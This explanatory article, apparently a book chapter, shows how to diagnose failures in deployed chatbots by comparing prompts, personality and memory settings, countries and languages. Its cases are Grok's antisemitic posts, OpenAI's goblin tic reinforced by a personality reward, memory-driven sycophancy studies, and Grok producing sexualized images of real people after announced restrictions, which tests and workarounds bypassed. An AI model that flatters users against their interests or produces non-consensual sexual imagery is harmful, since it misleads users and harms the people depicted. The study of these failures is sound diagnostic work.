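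The New York Times later ran the closest thing to an outside test, putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API with the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, without those prompts, was much more neutral. This is good evidence that xAI's prompts could change Grok's political answers, but it doesn't reproduce what happened on July 8. The Times asked survey questions instead of replaying hostile threads. It also relied on published prompts, and Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct was missing from their history. Outsiders couldn't test the lines xAI blamed until the company released its statement.

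A second prompt change complicates the timing. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims. About nine hours after the hidden update went live, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were already complaining of such a tilt. The hidden update can't explain any antisemitic post from before 11 PM on July 7. Outsiders could check for such posts if they had a complete, dated list, but many of the posts have since been deleted.

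Later events suggest that the published instruction wasn't enough by itself to cause the outburst. xAI removed it from Grok 3 after the incident, but the prompt for the newly released Grok 4 had similar wording, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. On July 15 xAI restored the permission for the public bot, and The Decoder's history of the prompts lists no second outburst since then. The published and hidden instructions could still have had a worse effect together than either had alone. xAI did not say whether its ablations included the published instruction.

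New weights were another possible cause. Grok 4 came out late on July 9, and *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested the bot's behavior might have been a "soft launch" of it. If so, similar behavior should have appeared wherever people used Grok 4, even without the obsolete lines. At first glance it did, since *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that the model consistently answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname and nothing else.

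xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that Grok 4 had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The company changed the prompt so that the model would not trust outside sources about its own identity. If xAI is right, one product's failure had spread to another through web search, much as colleagues with different versions can affect each other's results in an A/B test. The second failure would then say little about what the two products' weights had in common. Asking the same question with search turned off would test this, because a surname that came from the weights should still appear.

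### Whether the prompt released something already in the weights

xAI's evidence supports the claim that the obsolete lines were necessary for the outburst. It doesn't follow that the weights played no part. None of the 11 lines mentions Jews, Hitler or a video game. An instruction to be blunt and engaging could produce rude jokes or unpopular opinions about tax, and something else must explain why it produced praise for Hitler. Some of the content may have come from users' posts, but Johnston's example had no such posts to copy. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers had all probably played a role.

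xAI's ablations couldn't settle this because they varied the prompt while the weights stayed the same, like the farmer who kept only one strain of fowl and blamed the corn. The missing test is to give the same lines and the same threads to other companies' models. Suppose the lines raised the rate of antisemitic replies from 0% to 15% with Grok and from 0% to 1% with the others. The prompt would be the trigger in every case, but most of the harm would depend on something particular to Grok's weights. If all the models reached 15%, there would be no reason to single Grok out.

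The Times's results give some support to the idea that the weights have tendencies of their own. After the July 11 prompt moved many of Grok's answers to the right, its answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Swindle (2026), in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, reports that Grok ranked last of six models in tests the Anti-Defamation League ran between August and October 2025. Those tests are weaker evidence because they came after the incident and measured a different ability.

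If the lines would have made any model misbehave, xAI fixed the problem by deleting them. But if they brought out a tendency specific to Grok, deleting them stopped the posts without removing the tendency from the weights, and a differently worded instruction or a persistent user might bring it out again.

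## Comparing users by personality and memory settings

Users often change the deployment configuration themselves. Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could pick a personality called "Nerdy", which came with its own system prompt. Most chatbots can also remember details from a user's earlier conversations. If failures are concentrated among people with one setting, the investigator can examine the text that comes with it. But people who choose different settings also ask the model different things, so the setting may not be the cause.

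### Separating a setting from the people who choose it

Someone who picks a nerdy personality for the model probably talks more about role-playing games than the average user. This makes the user's interests a confounder. If the model mentions goblins to that person more often, the personality prompt may be responsible, or the user may have brought up goblins first.

To remove it, an engineer can sample requests from people who chose the setting and from people who didn't, then run each request many times, switching the setting on or off at random. The table gives invented rates of goblin mentions per 1,000 responses.

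| Who wrote the requests | Nerdy off | Nerdy on |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose Nerdy | 4 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 20 |

In ordinary use, the company sees only the 80 and the 1, so the prompt appears to multiply mentions by 80. The other two cells show that it multiplies them by 20 in both groups. The remaining factor of 4 comes from differences in what the two groups ask about.

Replaying single requests misses the effect of users' reactions. A commenter on the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humor and told GPT-5.5 they liked it when it mentioned goblins. They reported that goblins and tiny hats then turned up every other turn. To measure this effect, a company would have to randomly assign users to the setting and follow whole conversations.

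### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

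With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the relative rate per response is:

relative rate = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The average response with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it. The figure is based on total mentions, so a response that mentions goblins five times counts five times. The ratio could be lower if it compared the share of responses that mention goblins at least once.

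OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly. Users' interests may well have inflated the relative rate of 78, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose the prompt has no effect and goblins come up only in conversations about fantasy. The relative rate then can't exceed fantasy's share of Nerdy responses divided by its share of other responses. If fantasy makes up 2% of other responses, the relative rate can't exceed 50, even if Nerdy users talk about nothing else.

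The Nerdy prompt seemed the obvious cause. It told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The earlier totals also fit this explanation. Mentions had risen by 175%, to 2.75 times the old total. If Nerdy already accounted for two thirds of them in November, everyone else's mentions would have come to 2.75 × 33.3%, or about 92% of the old total, so mentions outside the Nerdy personality need not have risen. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers.

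### Why the prompt was only part of the cause

An unchanged prompt doesn't explain why a habit grows from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that its personality training was strengthening the habit, and used Codex to examine the training records. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

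If creatures had no effect on the reward, answers with creatures would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. That would be modest evidence by itself, because anyone who audits enough reward signals will find an odd one, but it is stronger here because the user data had already linked the problem to this personality.

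The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It gave no rates, but suppose mentions rose from 8 to 24 per 1,000 responses with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. If the prompt alone were responsible, the rate without it would have stayed at 0.1. Because both rates tripled, the relative rate stayed at 80. An investigator who tracked only the relative rate would see a stable quirk of one personality and miss that mentions were increasing for all users.

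OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began mentioning goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and this strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the habit could have spread this way, but not how much these examples contributed.

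GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses left out. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice and banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction, and *Goblin Mode* reports that it posted a plot from its own traffic confirming the habit. Although OpenAI had first traced the habit to a prompt, it was now in the model's weights.

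The next table separates what OpenAI learned from users' traffic from what it could learn only from its training records.

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Responses to users |
| Nerdy gave 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions | Responses to users, split by personality |
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Training outputs and their reward scores |
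| Mentions rose in similar proportion without the Nerdy prompt | Samples taken during training |
| Creature words were common in GPT-5.5's examples | Fine-tuning data |
| GPT-5.5 used the words more, without Nerdy | Responses to users |

OpenAI could see from the user data where the behavior was strongest, and therefore which part of training to inspect. The last row shows that the behavior could occur without the retired prompt, but OpenAI could not have identified the reward from traffic alone.

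A quick outside test couldn't either. Shortly before OpenAI published its account, *Goblin Mode* tested GPT models through the API, asking several questions ten times each. Asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. *Goblin Mode* treats the results as evidence against training from human feedback as the origin. But a habit of using goblins as metaphors in longer answers may not show up in one-word replies. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins in ten answers to an open question about fantasy, but that result is compatible with goblins appearing in as many as 26% of such answers.

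OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it did both, if a later model mentions goblins less often, we won't be able to tell which measure worked.

### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

OpenAI's case raises the question of whether habits trained under one prompt always spread to others, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using a different system prompt for each model. One prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They measured how often each model mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under others.

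The table gives averages for three training prompts. "Default" means training with no added system prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the special prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Default, then special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model learned a habit only under the special prompt, the habit appeared almost entirely under that prompt. After earlier goblin training under the default, the same special training also raised goblin mentions outside the special prompt. Most of the 68.0% was already there after the first stage, but the special training added about 22 percentage points, which is still far more than 0.4%.

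Zhao and colleagues think a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. They expect a trained habit to spread widely if training changes this persona, and to stay local if the training prompt evokes a very different one. They found supporting evidence in the models' internal activity. The closer a training prompt's persona was to the default before training, the more widely the habit tended to spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

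These models learned only by imitating examples, while OpenAI's also learned from rewards, so the same mechanism may not explain ChatGPT's goblins. A concentration of failures in one setting doesn't show how far the habit has spread. To find out, investigators have to compare the failure rate without the setting to an older model's rate on the same requests.

### Memory and sycophancy

The effects of memory are smaller and harder to measure than a 78-fold difference. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said, without publishing figures, that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

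Both parts of that statement could be true. Suppose memory raises the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 30% for one user in 20 and does nothing for the rest. The overall share then rises only from 10% to 11%. A company would need almost 15,000 answers with memory and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. If it knew which users were susceptible, about 60 answers from them in each condition would be enough.

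*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini in place of their usual ones, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then wrote ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They gave these requests to five models under three conditions: with no context, with each student's conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. Because the requests were the same for every student and condition, differences in what students ask couldn't confound the comparison.

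The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority verdict of three human judges 81.5% of the time in a sample of 300 answers.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
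| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

The changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or politics.

Some of the change had nothing to do with the students. When the researchers added unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Any long context could therefore have caused most of Gemini's 12-point rise with the students' conversations. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because Llama produced nonsense with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

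The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, so the last column combines the effects of the notes and the instruction. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction matters more. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two effects. Models were sycophantic 2.38 times as often with extracted memories as with ordinary chat history on science questions, and 1.55 times as often on moral questions. The corresponding ratios for the wording of the memory prompt were 1.84 and 1.31. These results suggest that both contribute, but that the notes matter more.

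Memory can also cause factual errors. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to factual questions with and without a remembered detail about the user that points to a wrong answer. Adding the detail made all three models tested less accurate, and more of their errors matched the user's mistake.

### A larger test with invented users

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used more models and controls. Its test has 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt the model into agreeing when it shouldn't, written for 953 fictional people. The factorial design crosses five subject areas, seven persuasive tactics, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement, giving 210 combinations.

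The researchers gave the messages to 14 models with no context and under 12 other conditions. Those conditions differed in whether the model got a one-paragraph profile of the user, whether the profile was the right one, and what conversation came between the profile and the message. An automated grader counted how often the model endorsed a claim it should have challenged. The grader's verdicts matched those of the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 answers.

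| Text added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| The user's profile, then the math, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| The user's profile, then the user's conversations | +3.53 points |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |

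The second and third rows are the important controls. A wrong profile and a long technical text each had little effect, so the 6.97-point rise must depend on what the profile says about the user. Unlike a wrong profile, another person's conversations did raise inappropriate agreement.

The profile's effect also depended on its distance from the message. When the technical text came between them, adding a profile raised the rate by 2.42 − (−1.45) = 3.87 points, a little over half the increase seen when the profile came directly before the message. If a product places a user's notes only at the beginning of the model's input, memory should do more harm in short conversations than in long ones. A company could check this in its own traffic.

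### Why the results differ between models

The right profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Every model got the same profiles and messages, so the difference comes from the models. A memory feature that is nearly harmless with one model could cause a serious problem with another, and could start to fail when a company replaces the weights without changing the memory system.

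The size of the effect also depends on the test. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy rose by 45 points in the first study. In the second, the largest increase was 21.4 points, for GPT-4o Mini, so Gemini's can't have been larger than that. Jain and colleagues used real students, personal dilemmas and an instruction to personalize, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fictional people and a broader range of claims. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

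The studies also seem to disagree about newer OpenAI models, since GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in the first and GPT-5.2 became somewhat more agreeable in the second. The difference between the models could explain this, but a study with 38 students could also miss a rise of a few points.

### What turning memory on and off can establish

Comparing users with memory on and off is much riskier than comparing users with and without the Nerdy personality, because a small difference between the groups can produce an effect as large as the one being investigated. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, models given no added context agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who weren't open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from the most open people.

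Suppose 60% of messages from users with memory on are of the closed kind, compared with 20% from users with memory off, and the rest are of the most open kind. Even if memory has no effect, the expected rates are:

memory on: 0.6 × 34.2% + 0.4 × 14.0% ≈ 26.1%

memory off: 0.2 × 34.2% + 0.8 × 14.0% ≈ 18.0%

The 8-point gap is larger than the average effect of a profile in the experiment, and it comes entirely from who turned memory on.

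Running the same requests with and without a user's notes avoids this problem. If the failure rate changes by more than chance would explain, the added text is a cause of the failures. To find out what it is about that text, an investigator needs further controls:

| Added text | What a similar rise in failures would suggest |
|---|---|
| Another user's notes | The content of this user's notes isn't the reason |
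| Unrelated text of the same length | Long input is enough |
| The instruction to personalize, without notes | The instruction is enough |
| The notes, without the instruction | The notes are enough |

Such tests don't rule out the weights as a cause, since the harm may depend on the weights and the notes together. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was partly meant to make better use of memory, users with memory on could have got worse answers even if their stored notes hadn't changed. OpenAI could check this by testing the old and new weights with both the old and new notes.

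Outsiders can't make this comparison properly, because companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the API. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles, and commercial systems may choose and present notes differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their test measures how sensitive models are to profiles, and they don't offer it as an estimate of how often real users get sycophantic answers.

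A company can run a live experiment on its memory feature by turning memory on for a random group of new users or off for a random group of long-standing users. New users start with empty notes, so any harm may take weeks to appear. Turning memory off for long-standing users shows the effect of accumulated notes immediately. However, those users may start explaining their circumstances again in each conversation, which would put some of the missing text back into the model's input and make the effect of memory look smaller than it is.

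## Comparing countries and languages

When complaints about a hosted model come mainly from one country, the cause may be something specific to the country or to its language. Most people in France write in French, so a filter that applies only in France and a model that is worse at French can produce the same complaints. The language is already in the model's input, but the country is tied to the user's account or connection, and the model can't respond to it unless some part of the system adds it to the input.

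If the same text gets different results in two countries, the likely causes are a local policy or filter, a route to different servers, or a rollout that reached one country first. Results can differ between languages without any of these causes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used the same generation settings in every language, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unusable answers 0.5% of the time in English and 29.3% of the time in Russian. The stray Thai characters in Claude's answers in 2025 appeared for people who had written in English, so they were a symptom of a failure and not a difference between languages.

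### Crossing country with language

An investigator can separate the effects of country and language by sending the same requests in both languages from both countries. The accounts should be new and have the same plan, settings and app version. The four combinations should run in random order, so that a change partway through the test doesn't affect only one of them. The table gives invented refusal rates for harmless medical questions, with 1,000 requests in each cell.

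| Language | Sent from Canada | Sent from France |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 6% |
| French | 5% | 9% |

Moving from Canada to France adds 4 percentage points in either language, which is the country effect. Switching from English to French adds 3 points in either country, which is the language effect. Chance typically moves the difference between two cells by about 1 point, so both effects are probably real. In ordinary traffic the company would mostly see English from Canada and French from France, so it couldn't tell how much of the 7-point gap came from each cause.

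The effects of country and language don't always simply add together. Suppose the refusal rate were 9% for French requests from France and 2% in the other three cells. The interaction, calculated as in the swap test, would be 9 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 7 points. Neither the country nor the language would cause extra refusals by itself. A filter that runs only in France and recognizes only French words would produce this pattern.

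Filters outside the model can also cause differences between languages, because they read the text too. The form of a refusal is a clue to its source. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into errors, canned messages and replies the model generates, and treats the first two as signs of guardrails outside the model. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test in Chinese and English about Taiwan's sovereignty, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors for sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model. If the weights can be downloaded, an investigator can run them without the company's filters and see which refusals remain.

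A new prompt can also make a model behave differently across languages. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models of the kind that organizations run on their own machines. Adding a prefix about a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of violence-related test prompts from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Someone who saw only the sudden rise in refusals for German users might blame the model's German, although the refusal rates in the two languages were almost equal before the prefix was added.

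### A crossed test of ChatGPT

In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) varied country and language separately in logged-out ChatGPT sessions, using connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia. The test measured product recommendations, which are easier to count than most failures. For one question, Żatuchin asked for accounting software for freelancers six times in each combination of country and language. The table shows how often ChatGPT named the most frequently mentioned supplier from the country of the connection.

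| Language of the question | From Berlin | From Istanbul |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Lexware, 5 of 6 | Paraşüt, 6 of 6 |
| English | Lexware, 3 of 6 | No Turkish supplier in any run |

When the question was in Turkish, changing the location of the connection changed which country's suppliers ChatGPT recommended. When the connection was in Istanbul, ChatGPT stopped recommending local suppliers if the question was in English instead of Turkish. Language had no such effect on a question about project management software, where no local supplier appeared in any language.

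The Turkish answers from Berlin addressed a person freelancing in Germany, so some part of the system had passed the location to the model. A difference between countries could therefore still come from the model's weights, since the model may be responding to a location in the system prompt or in search results. Żatuchin found that API requests carry no user location, so an investigator can test this by adding different countries to the prompt through the API. If the same differences appear, telling the model the country is enough to produce them.

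Six runs per combination can show only large effects. ChatGPT's top recommendation also changed between identical runs for four of six questions, so comparing one screenshot from each country would prove very little. Żatuchin runs a company that sells such measurements and discloses this conflict of interest.

### What can spoil the comparison

Testers often use a VPN to make a connection appear to come from another country. The company may recognize the VPN's address, or infer the country from the account's phone number or payment card. It could then treat both connections as coming from the same country, which would hide a real difference, or restrict all VPN users, which would create a false one. A VPN server in the tester's own country is a useful control, because its results should match those of the ordinary connection.

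An account's history can contain signs of the country or language that the tester is trying to vary. Testers can avoid this by staying logged out, but then they get only the free version and may not know which model they are using. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that chatbots cite on mental health, had this problem. All its testers were also in the US, so its results for other languages may not hold for people who live where those languages are spoken. Companies sometimes release a feature late in certain countries or not at all, so testers should also compare version numbers and available features before they compare answers.

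Translations can make a question vaguer, ruder or more suspicious than the original. Using several independent translations of each question would show how much the wording matters. Automated scoring can also mistake an ordinary word for a company name. Żatuchin's program at first found a Turkish supplier called Kolay in four of the six Turkish answers from Berlin, but none of those answers had named the company, because "kolay" is also the Turkish word for "easy".

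The country a question is about can matter more than the country it comes from. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared refusals of questions about the same political activity in China, in a foreign country and in a fictional place, and found that Chinese-developed models' refusals depended on whether the place was China. Testers who adapt their questions to each country would mistake this for an effect of the user's location. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question can also lead a model to assume a particular country's legal system. A tenant in California who asks a question in Chinese might then get a correct description of Chinese tenancy law, which is useless to them.

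### Swiss referendums in four languages

Switzerland publishes official explanations of its referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave these texts to nine leading models and asked for a yes or no on 48 national votes. Because the texts were already available in all four languages, the study did not have to translate the explanations. Each model answered on every vote in each language and at three levels of detail, with the temperature set to zero.

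The table shows results for four models with the shortest texts. The last column leaves out refusals.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

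Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% yes rate is based on only about 28 answers. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the rate to about 48%, still far above its 17% in German. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, because answers can vary even at temperature zero. Asking each question several times in one language would show how often the answers change.

Barmettler sent everything through one API, OpenRouter, and didn't vary the user's location, so the results can't reflect differences between users' countries. The study also found no sign that models had learned the politics of each language's speakers. French- and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but the gaps between models' French and German answers didn't correlate with the gaps between how French- and German-speaking cantons voted. With only 48 votes, the test could easily have missed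 a weak relationship.

Refusal rates also varied with language and text length. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German questions but only 54% in Romansh, and 13% when it got the full text. Grok 4.20 instead refused more often with longer texts, especially in French. Testing only one length would therefore have given a misleading picture of how language affects refusals. It is also unclear from this test whether the refusals came from the weights or from filters, because the models ran on hosted services.

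When refusals are rare, an overall rate can hide a concentration in a few languages. *HealMed* (2026) asked GPT-4o medical questions in nine languages and collected 400 answers in each. The model refused 0.44% of the time, or in about 16 of 3,600 answers, but 14 of those refusals were in Zulu and Swahili. *HealMed* cautions that company policy may explain part of such differences.

### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

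In late 2025, people on X began asking Grok to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualized images, as Vergnolle (2026) describes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The company introduced restrictions in stages, and they varied by country, subscription and product.

The first came on Friday, January 9, when Grok started telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the standalone app stayed free. The limit on X applied only to free users who replied publicly to Grok. According to TechSpot, free users could still edit images on the desktop site or by holding a finger on a picture in the app. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that the paywall did not meaningfully limit the model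 itself.

X announced further rules on the evening of Wednesday, January 14. The first stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The second blocked everyone from generating such images through the Grok account or the Grok feature inside X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quotes the statement. TechSpot names the UK as one of those jurisdictions. X also repeated that only subscribers could create or edit images. LBC pointed out that the announcement left it unclear whether the rules covered the standalone app.

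Journalists and researchers soon tested the restrictions:

| Date in January | Tester | Location | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | AI Forensics | Not given | Images posted by Grok on X | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half around New Year |
| 14–16 | Reuters | US and UK | Grok chatbot | Complied with 45 of 55 requests |
| 15 | Associated Press | California for one account | "Edit image" button on X; standalone site and app | Editing still available to free users |
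| 26 | CBS News | UK, and Belgium and the US by VPN | Grok on X for verified users; standalone app | Complied in all three places |
| 27–28 | Reuters | US and UK | Grok chatbot | Complied with 29 of 43 requests |

The Associated Press result is in Kurtenbach (2026), *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, and the Reuters results are in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

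AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) interprets the fall in the share of revealing images on X as a sign of new safeguards. Much of the fall came before X announced the rules on January 14, so either X acted before the announcement or something else changed. One possibility is the paywall, which removed most free users' public requests. Subscribers may ask for different pictures, so the share could have fallen even if Grok treated each request as before.

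### Where the safeguards were

Grok's behavior clearly differed between products. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced as many images, while the chatbot still complied with most requests. AI Forensics reports that the standalone site and app would make far more explicit images than Grok on X. If all these products used the same weights, the difference must come from each product's filters, prompts or account rules. But Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

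The evidence for a difference by country is much weaker, and comes mainly from X's own announcement. Reuters didn't publish separate results for the US and the UK. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* comes closest to comparing countries, but its test used a device in the UK, and X may have treated the VPN connections as British too. The UK result is the most informative because X had said it was blocking such images there, yet the block didn't work for that request on X. The standalone app also complied, which is less surprising because the announced country block covered only Grok on X.

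The chatbot complied with 82% of Reuters' first set of requests and 67% of the second, but this drop is weak evidence that xAI tightened the chatbot in late January. Even if the two sets had been equally difficult, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Only seven of the 24 failed requests drew a message calling the request inappropriate. The others got no reply, a generic error or pictures of different people, so it is hard to tell whether a safeguard or a malfunction caused those failures.

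The results may also have depended on who was in the photo. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that The Verge got such images of a male reporter from the app, the website and the chatbot on X. Reuters used photos of six men and three women. If a safeguard recognized mainly women, a different mix of photos would have given a different compliance rate even if Grok had not changed. A cleaner test would submit the same photos to each product from each country.

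Government responses also differed by country. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely, so a fall in harmful images from those countries would not show whether xAI's safeguards worked. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, but told CBS News that it covered only Grok on X, because the EU's Digital Services Act applies to designated platforms and the standalone app isn't one. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own investigation in October.

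## Searching many possible splits at once

To compare failures by country, product or memory setting, a company must first suspect that the attribute matters. Sometimes complaints continue but none of the obvious splits shows a clear difference, perhaps because the fault affects a combination that nobody thought to check, such as one version of an app on one type of server. The company can then record many attributes of each request, use a program to search for combinations with unusually many failures, and test the best candidates on new data.

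### Recording the attributes

The log needs a row for each request in a random sample, including successful requests. The columns might cover the product, app version, feature flags, server cluster, chip, plan, country, language and conversation length. They should hold the values at the time of the request, since a user's app version or flags may change before anyone investigates.

Lin, Curelea and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment*, describe how Facebook did this for its servers. They recommend fixed columns with fixed values instead of free text. In their example, one tool logs a restart as "reboot" and another as "AC Cycled", so a search for either phrase misses the restarts logged by the other tool. They also leave out columns that identify single events, such as timestamps and job numbers, because the search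 would otherwise find a perfect association between each failed request's ID and failure.

### Finding combinations with excess failures

Facebook's program first lists every combination of attributes that is common among the failures, then keeps those that are more common there than elsewhere. It uses two measures:

support = failures with the combination / all failures

lift = failure rate with the combination / overall failure rate

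A lift of 1 means the combination makes no difference. Lin and colleagues explain why the failure rate alone isn't enough. Suppose there are 100 failures and a million successes, and an attribute appears in all the failures but only 1% of the successes. Fewer than 1% of requests with that attribute fail, which looks harmless, but the lift is about 99.

Lift is smaller than the relative rate because the overall average includes the suspect group. For goblin mentions, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality had a relative rate of 78 and a lift of about 27.

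In the next table, an invented company has logged 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 failed. The real fault occurs only when a new app version sends a request to an older chip. Such requests fail 11% of the time, and all others 1%.

| Combination | Requests | Failures | Support | Lift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 30,000 | 600 | 30% | 1.0 | Dropped, lift below 2 |
| New app | 50,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 1.5 | Dropped, lift below 2 |
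| Older chip | 20,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 3.0 | Dropped, a longer rule is better |
| New app, older chip | 10,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 5.5 | Kept |
| New app, older chip, Europe | 3,000 | 330 | 16.5% | 5.5 | Dropped, Europe adds nothing |

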